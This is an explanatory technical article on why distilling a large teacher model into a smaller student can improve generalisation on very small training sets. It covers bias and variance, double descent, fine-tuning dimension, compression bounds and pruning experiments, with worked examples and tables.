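# Why distilling a large model can improve generalisation on very small training sets

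## What distillation and overfitting are

Knowledge distillation trains one machine learning model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, usually larger model, the teacher. Engineers use it mainly to save money and computing power, and they expect to lose some accuracy. On small training sets, however, the student sometimes predicts new cases better than the same model does after ordinary training. Occasionally it even outperforms its teacher. In *Students Need More Attention* (2020), Si, Wang and colleagues found that a six-layer student scored higher than its twelve-layer teacher at sorting patient messages by urgency.

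Distillation may improve generalisation partly because the student has fewer parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and so overfits less, which is the usual explanation. But a student also trains on different targets from an ordinary model, and the teacher may pass on information that the small dataset does not contain. Many experiments change several of these factors at once.

Distillation began as a way to make models easier to deploy. Bucila, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil (2006) compressed large ensembles (groups of models whose predictions are combined) into smaller, faster single models. These were meant for companies with huge numbers of cases to classify, handheld computers with little storage, and hearing aids with little processing power. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) gave distillation its name and standard form in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. They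 had a similar aim, since a slow, bulky model is acceptable during training but not when serving millions of users. They also found, in a test on 3% of a speech dataset (still some 20 million examples), that training on a teacher's outputs can limit overfitting.

### Overfitting, bias and variance

A classifier learns from a training set, which is made up of examples paired with their correct answers, or labels. Training adjusts the model's parameters in small steps to lower a loss, a number that measures how far its predictions are from the labels. Training error is the model's error on the training set. Test error is its error on examples the developers held back from training, and it better predicts how the model will do in use. Overfitting means fitting accidental patterns in the training set, so that the model does worse on new data than on its training data.

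Suppose someone labels 300 emails, half of them complaints, and 200 of the words in them have nothing to do with complaining and occur in exactly three emails each. By chance, about a quarter of these words, some 50, will appear only in complaints or only in the other emails. A flexible model can reduce its training error by treating all 50 as evidence, but those words won't help it classify next month's emails and can cause mistakes. With 30,000 emails, each word would occur in about 300 of them and would almost never appear in only one group by chance.

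Statisticians describe the same problem in terms of bias and variance. Imagine training one model design on a hundred different samples of 300 emails. Variance is how much the hundred resulting models disagree with one another, and bias is how far their average lies from the truth. Hoiem, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Curves for Analysis of Deep Networks*, write the relation for a training set of n examples as:

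squared test error = bias² + noise² + σ²/n

Noise is the error that no model can remove, because the same input sometimes has different labels. The last term is the variance, and σ² reflects how strongly the model reacts to the particular examples it gets. The formula applies to numerical predictions scored by squared error. The algebra is messier for classifiers, but the same idea applies.

Only the variance term depends on n, so going from 30,000 examples to 300 leaves bias and noise unchanged and multiplies the variance by a hundred. A variance of 0.001, too small to notice, becomes 0.1, which may be much larger than the other terms. Hoiem and colleagues also fitted curves to the errors of real image classifiers trained on 25 to 400 images per class. A constant plus a term that shrinks as a power of n matched the errors very closely (R² of 0.998). In theory, the power is usually −0.5,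 so four times as much data halves that term.

A model with more parameters tends to have less bias and more variance, because it can express more rules, including wrong ones that happen to fit the training data. This is the textbook reason to expect a small model to do better on a small dataset, but large neural networks often depart from this tendency. Most of them are over-parameterised, meaning they have more parameters than they need to fit every training example exactly, yet many predict new cases well. This is partly due to regularisation, which is anything in training that favours simpler solutions over a closer fit to the data. Common forms are stopping training early and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network at each step. Distillation can also act as a regulariser.

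### How distillation works

A classifier first computes a raw score, or logit, for each class. A formula called the softmax then turns the scores z into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature. It is 1 in ordinary use, and higher values spread the probability more evenly. Take a photograph of a wolf and a teacher that has three classes to choose from:

| | Wolf | Dog | Tractor |
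|---|---|---|---|
| Label from the dataset | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Teacher's raw score | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Teacher's probability at T = 1 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Teacher's probability at T = 2 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |

The label from the dataset is a hard label, which gives one class probability 1. The teacher's rows are soft labels, which spread probability over the classes. Raising the temperature gives the unlikely classes more weight without changing the order of the classes. Here, the two wrong classes together rise from 13% of the probability to 33%.

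Distillation starts from a finished teacher. The developer runs each training example through it and keeps the probabilities it produces at some temperature above 1. The student then processes the same example at the same temperature, and training adjusts the student's parameters to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's. Usually the student also trains on the dataset's own labels, this time with its temperature at 1. The standard loss adds the two parts:

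L = α · CE(label, student at T = 1) + (1 − α) · T² · KL(teacher at T ‖ student at T)

CE is cross-entropy, which for a hard label is minus the logarithm of the probability that the student gives to the correct class. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum over classes of p_teacher · log(p_teacher / p_student), which is zero only when the two sets of probabilities match. The weight α runs from 0 to 1. At α = 1 the loss reduces to label training, the ordinary training used as the baseline for distillation. At α = 0 the student is trained only on the teacher's outputs.

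In the wolf example, an untrained student might give each of the three classes a probability of one third. The label term then pushes the wolf score up with a gradient of size 0.67 and the dog and tractor scores down with 0.33 each. The teacher term at T = 2 pushes wolf up with 0.66, dog down with 0.18 and tractor down with 0.49. So the student learns from a single photograph that a wolf resembles a dog more than a tractor, which the hard label doesn't show.

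The factor T² keeps the gradients from the two terms similar in size. Hinton and colleagues showed that, without it, the gradient from the teacher's outputs shrinks roughly as 1/T². Changing the temperature would then also change the balance between labels and teacher. Some papers leave the factor out of the formula, including *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues, 2025).

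Developers choose α and T by trial. Hinton and colleagues generally got their best results with a considerably lower weight on the labels than on the teacher. With a teacher trained on handwritten digits, they used a temperature of 20 and found that anything above 8 worked about as well, but a student with only 30 units per layer did best between 2.5 and 4. They reasoned that a student too small to copy everything gains from ignoring the classes to which the teacher gives the lowest probabilities, as it does at a lower temperature. *Baby Llama* (Timiryasov and Tastet, 2023) set T to 2 and α to 0.5 for a language model. The loss is the same, except that the classes are the 16,000 possible next pieces of text and the student makes a prediction at every position.

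### What "very small" means

Researchers call datasets of very different sizes "small". Si and colleagues trained on about 1,400 messages, each with one label. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Multistage Collaborative Knowledge Distillation from a Large Language Model*, started from as few as 50 labelled sentences. Ogueji, Ahia and colleagues (2022), in *Intriguing Properties of Compression on Multilingual Models*, had 100 sentences each for Javanese, Burmese and Yoruba. These are low-resource languages, meaning that little text or few labelled examples are available for training. They studied pruning, which removes weights from a network and involves no teacher. Timiryasov and Tastet call a dataset of ten million words small.

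Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Knowledge Distillation in Post-Training*, call anything under 80,000 instruction-response pairs "low-data", though some of their other tasks have about a thousand examples, such as 997 sentences for translation between Assamese and English. Lanzillotta and colleagues mostly measure the size of the student's training set as a percentage of the teacher's, and go down to 2%. One of their datasets is also small in absolute terms, with 1,020 photographs of flowers in 102 classes, or ten per class.

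These numbers are not directly comparable. A labelled message gives a model one answer to learn from, whereas a language model learns by predicting every word, so ten million words give it about ten million predictions to learn from. What the model learned beforehand matters even more. Timiryasov and Tastet's models started with random parameters and trained only on their ten million words. Si and colleagues used versions of BERT, a language model that its developers had already trained on about 3.3 billion words of Wikipedia and books. This earlier training is called pretraining, and later training on a specific task is called fine-tuning. A pretrained model has already learned much of the language, so it needs its thousand labels only to learn which distinctions matter for the task.

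### Where the teacher's information comes from

A student can train on outputs from an outside-data teacher, one that learned from data the student never sees. Liu and colleagues, for example, distilled from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which its developers had trained on a larger and more varied collection than the student's. The outputs of such a teacher may contain information that the small dataset lacks. A gain from them is not very mysterious, because the student indirectly gets some of the benefit of the extra data.

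A gain from a same-data teacher is harder to explain. This teacher is trained only on the small dataset that the student also gets, so any information about the task in its outputs must come from that dataset or from how the teacher was built and trained. For example, Timiryasov and Tastet trained two teachers, with 360 million and 705 million parameters, on only the ten million words they used to train their 58-million-parameter student.

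Even when a teacher and student are said to train on the same data, the teacher may have had other advantages. In their main experiments, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a teacher with 70 billion parameters and students with 1 to 8 billion on identical sets of instructions, but the teacher was already much stronger after pretraining. In the handwritten-digit experiment of Hinton and colleagues, the teacher trained on images shifted by up to two pixels, while the student saw only the originals. The researchers concluded that the soft labels passed on some of what the teacher had learned from the shifted images.

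The teacher can also label additional examples. Zhao and colleagues had 50 labelled sentences and, for their largest dataset, 20,000 unlabelled ones. They put 30 of the labelled sentences into a prompt for GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI language model, and had it write answers for the unlabelled ones. They then trained a much smaller model, with 220 million parameters, on those answers. OpenAI's interface did not return probabilities, so these were hard labels and the temperature played no part. The student trained on 400 times as many examples as the labelled set contained. GPT-3.5 Turbo was also an outside-data teacher, so the student may benefit from the teacher's wider training as well as from the larger number of examples.

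### The four models that separate the causes

A small student that beats a large teacher differs from it in both size and training targets. Separating the two effects requires a large model and a small one, each trained once on labels and once on a teacher's outputs. The simplest case is when the teacher and student train on the same data, because the teacher is then also the large model trained on labels. Hinton and colleagues' experiment on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, provides three of these four results. The figures are errors on the test set of 10,000 images.

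| Comparison | What the difference measures | Errors on MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Small model on labels, against large model on labels | Model size | 146 against 67 |
| Small model on teacher's outputs, against small model on labels | The teacher's targets | 74 against 146 |
| Small model on teacher's outputs, against the teacher | Net gain over the teacher | 74 against 67 |
| Large model on teacher's outputs, against large model on labels | The teacher's targets, with no change of size | No result |

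Going from the large model to the small one added 79 errors, and training on the teacher's targets removed 72, leaving the student 7 errors behind its teacher. MNIST has 60,000 training images, so this is weak evidence about small datasets. The comparison of sizes is also unfair, because the large network trained with dropout, limits on its weights and shifted images, and the small network trained on labels had none of these. Some of the 79 errors must come from the missing regularisation.

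When a student beats its teacher, the net gain alone doesn't show how much came from the smaller model size and how much from the teacher's outputs. Suppose a teacher gets 80% of test cases right and its student gets 82%. If the same small model trained only on labels gets 83%, shrinking the model raised accuracy by three points and the teacher's outputs lowered it by one, which would be a reason to skip distillation and train the small model on labels. If it gets 75%, shrinking lowered accuracy by five points and the teacher's outputs raised it by seven, which would be a strong argument for distilling.

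Researchers can isolate the effect of the targets by keeping everything else the same. Lanzillotta and colleagues train pairs of students with identical architecture and settings, one on labels and the other on the teacher's outputs. In their experiments with pretrained teachers, they tuned the settings for label training and reused them for distillation, so any advantage from tuning went to the baseline. Researchers can also rule out the effect of model size by giving the student the same architecture and size as its teacher, which is called self-distillation. If the student then outperforms the teacher, the improvement cannot come from having fewer parameters.

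When the teacher is trained on outside data, it is no longer the large model trained on the small dataset's labels, so the comparison needs that model as a fifth. Without it, a study cannot show how well a large network would have done on the student's own data.

Small test sets make all these differences hard to measure. With 350 test examples, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of about two points, so the two-point gain in the example above could easily be luck. Lanzillotta and colleagues repeated the training five times from different random starting points, which averages out the randomness in training but not in the choice of test examples.

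## How large models behave on small training sets

The usual explanation for the student's advantage assumes that a large model overfits a small dataset more than a small model does. In the textbook account, test error follows a U-shaped curve as model size grows. Adding parameters at first lowers both training and test error, but past some size test error rises while training error keeps falling. By this reasoning, a twelve-layer network trained on 1,400 messages is well past that size and has higher test error than a six-layer network.

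Large neural networks often don't follow this curve.

### Double descent

Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, measured how test error changes with model size. They used 10,000 MNIST digits to train a simple network whose first layer is random and fixed, so it learns only the weights on the features that layer produces. As they added features, test error first fell and then rose, peaking at about 10,000 features, one per example. At that size the network could just fit the whole training set, but it classified new digits very poorly. With more features the error fell again, eventually below its earlier minimum. Researchers call this pattern double descent, and they call the size at which a model can just fit its training data the interpolation threshold.

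The peak arises because a model at the threshold has essentially one way to fit all its examples, and that fit may require extreme weights. A larger model can fit them in many ways, and if training picks the one with the smallest weights, the resulting function tends to be smoother. Belkin and colleagues showed this with ten data points. A model with 40 random features fitted them with a weight vector of length 695, after scaling for the number of features. A model with 4,000 features needed a length of only 159 and produced a visibly smoother curve.

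In their ordinary two-layer networks, the peak came when the number of parameters roughly equalled the number of examples times the number of classes. For 4,000 digits in ten classes, that is 40,000 parameters, or a hidden layer of about 50 units. For a yes-or-no task with 300 emails, the peak would be near 300 parameters. This is a crude rule for networks that start from random weights, but it puts almost any modern network far past the peak on a small labelled dataset. Halving a network with 100 million parameters would only move it a little way back along the second descent, where smaller models do slightly worse. Language modelling may be different, because the model chooses among thousands of possible next pieces of text at every position. By the same rule, Timiryasov and Tastet's ten million words would put the peak at around 160 billion parameters, far more than their teachers had.

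In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) found the same pattern in deep image classifiers and in transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Instead of the parameter count, they used effective model complexity, which is the largest number of examples that a training procedure can fit almost perfectly. Test error can peak when this number is close to the size of the training set. Training for longer raises the effective complexity, so a single large network's test error can fall, rise and fall again during training.

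Wrong labels make the peak much higher. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the researchers saw a plateau with clean labels and a clear peak after they replaced some of the labels at random. Adding training data moves the peak towards larger models. At some sizes, a transformer that translated German into English did worse after training on 18,000 sentence pairs than on 4,000. Shrinking the dataset moves the peak towards smaller models, so a small model is more likely than a large one to be near it.

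Many developers will never see a peak in test error because they stop training before the model fits every example. Nakkiran and colleagues found that double descent often disappears when training is stopped at the right time, although it persisted in one of their image experiments. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) reports that it generally does not appear in studies of how language models improve with size. Double descent is therefore more useful as evidence against the textbook account than as a guide to choosing a model size.

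*Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models* (2020) measures a network's complexity by its effective dimensionality rather than its number of parameters. Effective dimensionality is roughly the number of directions in parameter space that the data determine. Among networks that fit their training data almost perfectly, this measure closely tracked test performance, and it can fall as a network grows. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) reports a related result on CIFAR-10. As networks grew past the threshold, the effective number of parameters they used on new images fell, while the number they used on training images kept rising.

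### A worked example

*Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) derives the error of a linear regression model with p parameters and n training examples. Each example has p unrelated features of equal variance, and the quantity to predict is a weighted sum of them plus noise of variance σ². The squares of the true weights add up to r², the signal strength. The model minimises squared error on the training set and, when many sets of weights fit perfectly, takes the one with the smallest sum of squares. Gradient descent starting from zero weights reaches the same solution.

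Write γ for p/n. The excess error, meaning the squared error on new data beyond what the noise makes unavoidable, approaches

σ² · γ / (1 − γ)  when γ < 1

r² · (1 − 1/γ) + σ² / (γ − 1)  when γ > 1

Below the threshold, the model has variance but no bias, and the variance grows without limit as γ approaches 1. Above the threshold, the variance falls again because the model spreads the noise over more weights. But the model is now biased, because n examples span only n of the p directions, so it misses a share 1 − n/p of the signal.

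The table assumes 100 examples, noise variance 1 and signal strength 5. The last column adds a ridge penalty on large weights, set to its best strength. The formulas are exact only for very large n and p, so the figures are approximate.

| Parameters | Bias | Variance | Excess error | With the best ridge penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.7 |
| 90 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 1.6 |
| 110 | 0.5 | 10 | 10.5 | 2.0 |
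| 200 | 2.5 | 1 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| 1,000 | 4.5 | 0.1 | 4.6 | 4.6 |

Going from 110 parameters to 200 cuts the error by two thirds, but the 50-parameter model is still far better. The best size past the peak is about 181 parameters, with an error just under 3.5. The 1,000-parameter model hardly improves on always predicting zero, which has an error of 5. So adding parameters past the peak helps, but it doesn't necessarily produce a model that beats a small one.

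This set-up favours small models, because in every row the model has exactly the features that matter. In practice a small model usually lacks some of them, a case Hastie and colleagues also analysed. Suppose a model with p features misses a share 1/(1 + p/100) of the signal, so that 100 features capture half of it. Their formula then gives an error of 7.7 for 50 parameters, 6.0 for 200 and 4.6 for about 550. Every model with fewer than 100 parameters does worse than predicting zero. The best model is large, but it barely does better than predicting zero.

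Large models have a clearer advantage when the features are many noisy measurements of a few hidden factors. Past the threshold, each extra feature helps average out the measurement noise, and the error keeps falling however large the model becomes. Hastie and colleagues note that this looks more like what researchers see in neural networks.

In the ridge column, which uses the best penalty, the peak disappears, and a model with 110 parameters has an error of 2.0, compared with 10.5 without a penalty. Much of the error that appears to come from model size is therefore due to the lack of regularisation. This matters for distillation because, if a regularised student beats an unregularised large model, the large model might have done just as well with a penalty of its own.

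Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, fitted three kinds of polynomial to three problems of varying complexity, using training sets of many sizes. The polynomials were of order 2, order 15, and order 15 with a penalty that grows with the order of each term. The penalised polynomial did as well as or better than the others at every size. It uses its higher-order terms only when they are needed to fit the data, so on a small dataset it behaves much like the order-2 polynomial.

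### When fitting noise does little harm

A model that fits every training example also fits the errors in the labels. Sometimes this barely affects its predictions, which researchers call benign overfitting. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out when it happens in the same kind of smallest-weights regression, but with features whose variances differ. Up to a constant factor, the noise in the labels adds

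σ² · (k/n + n/R)

to the error. Here k is the number of directions in which the inputs vary strongly, and R is the effective number of the remaining, low-variance directions. If those all have the same variance, R is simply how many there are. With 100 examples, 5 strong directions and 10,000 weak ones, the sum in brackets is 0.05 + 0.01 = 0.06. With only 1,000 weak directions it is 0.15. The model hides the noise in directions that hardly affect its predictions, so it needs many more of them than it has examples.

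The strong directions must also carry the signal, and the total variance of the inputs must be small compared with n. The worked example meets the condition on noise but not this condition on the signal. At 1,000 parameters, the noise adds only 0.1 to the error, but every direction has the same variance, so the model loses most of the signal along with the noise. The signal is harder to keep when n is very small, because the total variance must then be smaller.

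This theory covers few real cases. *The Implicit Bias of Benign Overfitting* (2022) shows that benign overfitting generally fails to occur in regression when the true relationship is not linear in the features, even for inputs that otherwise suit it. According to *Benign Overfitting and the Geometry of the Ridge Regression Solution* (2025), researchers understand it best in linear regression with a correctly specified model and know far less about it elsewhere, even in linear classification. These results therefore do not guarantee that a particular network will generalise from 300 emails.

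### Fine-tuning a pretrained model

These models learn everything from the training set, whereas fine-tuning only adjusts pretrained weights. If a small adjustment is enough, the total number of parameters is a poor predictor of how easily the model will overfit.

Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, measured how small the adjustment can be. They froze the pretrained weights and trained only d new numbers, which a fixed random projection spread across all the weights of the model:

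new weights = pretrained weights + P(d trained numbers)

They then looked for the smallest d that reached 90% of the score of full fine-tuning, and called it the intrinsic dimension of the task. In MRPC, which has about 3,700 training pairs, the model must judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. RoBERTa-Large, a successor to BERT with hundreds of millions of parameters, needed only 207 trained numbers, while the smaller BERT-Base needed 1,608. On a similar task with 363,000 pairs of questions, RoBERTa-Large needed 774 and BERT-Base needed 8,030.

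The larger model therefore needed the smaller adjustment, and this held as a general trend across eight families of pretrained models. The models also differed in how their developers had pretrained them, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. A controlled version would have cost too much. The effect of pretraining is better established. The researchers trained a RoBERTa-Base from scratch for 200,000 steps and measured the intrinsic dimension of six tasks every 10,000 steps. It fell steadily, although the model never saw those tasks during pretraining.

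Reaching 90% of full fine-tuning's score is a lower bar than it sounds. On MRPC, a well-tuned BERT has an F1 score (a common accuracy measure for yes-or-no tasks) of about 90, and always giving the more common answer scores 75. Ninety per cent of 90 is 81, only six points above that. Aghajanyan and colleagues used plain accuracy, so these scores don't carry over exactly, but training 207 parameters clearly doesn't achieve everything that full fine-tuning does. Even so, fine-tuning a large model on a few thousand examples is a much smaller learning problem than the model's parameter count suggests.

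Large pretrained models can do badly on small datasets. When developers fine-tune one several times with different random seeds, which set the starting weights of the final layer and the order of the examples, the scores often vary widely. Many researchers had blamed this on the small datasets. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020) tested this explanation in *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT* by cutting three datasets to 1,000 examples and fine-tuning the 24-layer BERT-Large 25 times on each. With the standard three passes over the data, many more runs failed than on the full datasets. A failed run did no better than always giving the most common answer.

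Three passes over 1,000 examples, in batches of 16, amount to only about 190 training steps. When the researchers trained on the same 1,000 examples for as many steps as the full dataset would have taken, the failures almost disappeared and the spread of scores returned to roughly its original level. Average scores were still lower than with the full data, as expected with fewer examples.

The training loss of the failed runs stayed close to that of a coin flip, so the model had not learned even its training examples, and overfitting was not the problem. The gradients, which determine how each weight is updated, had shrunk almost to nothing in the lower layers, so these layers barely changed. Part of the cause was that the usual training recipe omits a correction that makes the first steps smaller. Mosbach and colleagues restored it and trained for 20 passes instead of three. The table gives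 the mean score and standard deviation over 25 runs.

| Task | Training examples | Standard recipe | Corrected recipe, 20 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE: does one text follow from another? (accuracy) | 2,491 | 50.9 ± 4.5 | 67.3 ± 2.7 |
| MRPC: do two sentences mean the same? (F1) | 3,669 | 84.0 ± 3.9 | 90.3 ± 0.8 |
| CoLA: is a sentence grammatical? (correlation × 100) | 8,551 | 45.6 ± 25.6 | 62.1 ± 1.8 |

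On RTE, the standard recipe did worse on average than always giving the more common answer, which scores 53. In the longer runs, accuracy on held-out examples did not decline even when the training loss fell to 0.00001, where the textbook account would predict severe overfitting. Runs with the same training loss still differed noticeably on new examples, and Mosbach and colleagues attribute this remaining variation to generalisation.

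A student that beats a fine-tuned large teacher may therefore be beating a teacher whose training went wrong. Training the teacher properly would fix this, and the teacher might then also be good enough to label new examples for a student. Such instability probably doesn't explain the result of Si and colleagues, because their teacher had 12 layers and Mosbach and colleagues found no instability in BERT-Base, which has the same depth.

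### Compressible models and their guarantees

Theorists can bound a model's test error by how briefly someone could describe the trained model, whatever its number of parameters. Wilson gives a version of the bound that is easy to compute. Suppose a code chosen before anyone saw the training data can store the trained model in C bits. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

test error ≤ training error + √[ (C · ln 2 + 2 · ln C + ln(1/δ)) / 2n ]

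A model with a billion parameters can have a small C if its weights follow a simple pattern. Wilson also reports that, after training, larger networks often compress into less memory than smaller ones, though nobody fully understands why. When this happens, the bound is tighter for the larger model.

For a fine-tuned model, the pretrained weights add nothing to C because they were fixed before the small dataset was used. The 207 trained numbers for MRPC take 6,624 bits at 32 bits each. With 3,700 examples and δ = 0.05, the square-root term is 0.79, so under the bound a model with no training errors could still be wrong on up to 79% of new cases. The term falls to 0.10 only at about 230,000 examples. Storing the numbers at lower precision would reduce it, but with 300 examples even a 1,000-bit description gives a term above 1, which guarantees nothing. The method can be informative on larger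 datasets. Wilson cites a guarantee of at most 16.6% error on CIFAR-10 for a network with millions of parameters. On very small datasets, the formula shows which properties help a model generalise, but it doesn't guarantee that any given model will.

Aghajanyan and colleagues derived a similar bound on the gap between training and test error. The bound grows as √(d/n), where d is again the number of trained values, and holds only for models trained through their random projection. They did not determine whether ordinary fine-tuning stays within such a small space.

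In this theory, distillation is a way to measure a network's complexity. *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach* (Arora et al., 2018) introduced the method, which replaces a trained network with a simpler one whose score for every class stays within a small tolerance of the original's on every training example. If the simpler network has d parameters that can each take r values, there are r^d possible networks, so its test error can exceed the original's training error by only about √(d · log r / n), where n is the number of training examples. That training error also counts examples that the original gets right by less than the tolerance.

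Strictly, this guarantee covers only the compressed network. Grønlund, Høgsgaard and colleagues (2021), in *Compression Implies Generalization*, extended it to the original. *Generalization bounds via distillation* (2021) also covers the original network, with a bound that depends mainly on the complexity of its distilled version and the difference between the two networks' outputs. For a standard image network, ordinary methods bounded the gap between training and test error at 10¹⁵, when the real gap was about 0.1. Distilling the network barely changed its outputs and cut the bound by a factor of about 10¹⁰, to around 100,000. That bound is still uninformative, because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

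These bounds help explain why a large network generalises despite having many parameters, since its outputs are close to those of a much simpler network. They don't show that replacing it with the simpler network improves predictions, because two networks with nearly the same outputs also make nearly the same mistakes.

*On the Generalization of Knowledge Distillation* (2026) shows that, under certain conditions, the gap between the student's training and test error exceeds the teacher's by at most an amount that depends on how far the student's training process diverges from the teacher's. A student whose training stays close to a good teacher's therefore inherits most of the teacher's ability to generalise. A small gap does not guarantee that the student will beat the teacher, because the student must also be right more often than the teacher on the inputs where they disagree.

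## What shrinking the model does

The usual explanation for a small student's success, the capacity account, is that a model with fewer layers or weights has less room to memorise accidents of the training set, such as the chance words in the email example. Training then has to use the weights for patterns that recur across many examples, which increases bias. Jin, Carbin and colleagues (2022) note in *Pruning's Effect on Generalization Through the Lens of Training and Regularization* that researchers who prune networks have given the same explanation since the early 1990s.

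Shrinking a model lowers its squared error when its variance falls by more than its squared bias rises. Suppose that, with n training examples, a large model has a squared bias of 0.02 and a variance of 30/n, while a small one has a squared bias of 0.04 and a variance of 15/n. With 300 examples, the large model's error is 0.12 and the small one's is 0.09, leaving out the noise that neither can remove. With 30,000 examples, the large model has the lower error, 0.021 against 0.041. The errors are equal at 750 examples.

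This calculation depends on the smaller model having less variance, which is not always true past the interpolation threshold. The capacity explanation therefore needs direct evidence that smaller models memorise less and predict better as a result.

### Sorting patient messages by urgency

Si and colleagues based their experiment on the capacity account. They collected 1,756 messages that patients had sent through the web portal of a large academic medical centre. Heart specialists labelled 631 of them non-urgent, 955 medium and 170 urgent. The researchers trained on about 1,400 messages and tested on about 350.

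The teacher was a 12-layer BioBERT, a version of BERT with additional pretraining on biomedical papers. Its modified attention mechanism, which controls how much each word affects the result, could draw on key phrases from clinicians, such as "chest pain" for urgent messages. The students had the same design with six or three layers. They started from the first layers of the pretrained BioBERT and trained on the teacher's probabilities instead of the labels.

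The table gives averages over five training runs, with standard errors for F1. Precision is the share of a model's predictions for a class that are correct, and recall is the share of a class's messages that the model finds. F1 combines the two. All three scores are macro averages, which weight the classes equally, so the 170 urgent messages count as much as the 955 medium ones.

| Model | Parameters | Precision | Recall | F1 |
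|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioBERT, 12 layers, trained on labels | 110 million | 0.774 | 0.758 | 0.764 ± 0.010 |
| Teacher, 12 layers | 110 million | 0.784 | 0.797 | 0.789 ± 0.011 |
| Student, 6 layers | 66 million | 0.816 | 0.798 | 0.807 ± 0.009 |
| Student, 3 layers | 44 million | 0.768 | 0.816 | 0.780 ± 0.017 |

F1 rises from twelve layers to six, then falls at three, as the capacity account would predict. But the evidence for the rise is weak. The gap of 0.018 between the teacher and the six-layer student has a standard error of about 0.014. The runs differ only in their random seeds, so this error doesn't include variation from the choice of test messages. About 34 test messages are urgent, and misclassifying one changes macro recall by about 0.01. The student had the same recall as the teacher, and its advantage came entirely from precision.

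Even a reliable gap would not show that the smaller size caused it, because the student also trained on different targets and at a slightly lower learning rate. Si and colleagues report no six-layer model trained on the labels, the control that would separate the effect of size from that of the targets. They suggest that the 12-layer model may have overfitted, but their results table has only test scores, which can't confirm this.

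Another problem for a simple version of the capacity account is that even the three-layer student has about 30,000 parameters per training message, more than enough to memorise 1,400 labels. If shrinking helped, it probably changed which solution training found. Greater size also brought little benefit before the changes to the attention mechanism. The standard 12-layer BERT scored 0.761, the same as a far smaller recurrent network.

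### Whether smaller networks memorise less

Pruning tests the effect of size more directly, because the pruned network trains on the same labels as the full one. Developers commonly train a network, remove the smallest weights, set the learning rate back to an earlier value and train again, repeating this until the network is sparse enough. The pruned network often predicts better than the original, but it has also trained for many times longer.

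Jin and colleagues ran the same training schedule on image classifiers without removing any weights. On the standard datasets, the full-size network did at least as well as the best pruned one. For one network on CIFAR-10, the pruned and full-size versions performed indistinguishably until fewer than 1% of the weights were left. So the extra training alone was enough to produce the gain.

Size did matter when some labels were wrong. Pruning lowered the same network's test error by 5.2, 16.1 and 34.6 points when 15%, 30% and 60% of the CIFAR-10 labels, respectively, were replaced with random wrong ones. The full network trained on the longer schedule had an error 3.6 to 34.2 points higher than the pruned one.

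This is because the full network learned the wrongly labelled images about as well as the rest, with a training loss only 0.03 to 0.13 higher on them. The best pruned networks fitted the original labels far better than the wrong ones, with a loss gap of 1.38 to 2.97. Networks made narrower from the start showed much the same benefit. Their test error with wrong labels was at most 2.1 points worse than that of the pruned networks, but with the original labels they did worse than the pruned networks on four of five benchmarks.

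The capacity account therefore holds for wrong labels, at least on these image datasets, which have 50,000 examples or more. Small hand-labelled datasets can contain doubtful labels too. Si and colleagues found that their model's internal representations of urgent and medium messages overlapped heavily, and suspected that this was partly due to subjective labelling. A smaller model might do better on their data by not fitting the most arbitrary labels, but nobody has tested this.

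The effect also depends on how much a developer removes, and with noisy labels a modest cut in size can make a network worse. He, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Double Descent*, pruned image classifiers after making 20%, 40% or 80% of the labels wrong. Light pruning changed little. Further pruning lowered test accuracy while the network could still fit the training set, including the wrong labels. Heavier pruning raised test accuracy considerably, and extreme pruning ruined it. This is double descent in reverse, since removing weights takes the network back over the peak in test error. Removing weights at random also produced the drop in accuracy.

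He and colleagues also took a heavily pruned network that predicted well, restored its missing weights at zero, and continued training at a low learning rate. The network moved away from its earlier solution and overfitted severely, which is good evidence that having fewer weights had limited memorisation.

### Pruning a multilingual model

Ogueji and colleagues pruned multilingual BERT (mBERT), which has 177 million parameters, while fine-tuning it to find the names of people, places and organisations. In their main experiment, they trained one model on 40 languages together. They removed 50% to 98% of the weights outside the embeddings, which are the numbers that represent each word or piece of a word and make up 91 million of the parameters. They report F1 scores averaged over three runs.

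Moderate pruning helped 26 of the 40 languages, but most of the gains were tiny. At 50% sparsity, only four languages gained more than 0.01. Ogueji and colleagues report that the languages with the least training data gained the most, and that all three languages with 100 training sentences benefited. They also fine-tuned separate models on ten of the languages, including Javanese and Yoruba. The table compares the two approaches.

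| Training data | Unpruned | 50% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 98% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of 40 languages, trained together | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Javanese, with the other 39 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| Burmese, with the other 39 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.36 |
| Yoruba, with the other 39 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Javanese alone (100 sentences) | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
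| Yoruba alone (100 sentences) | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

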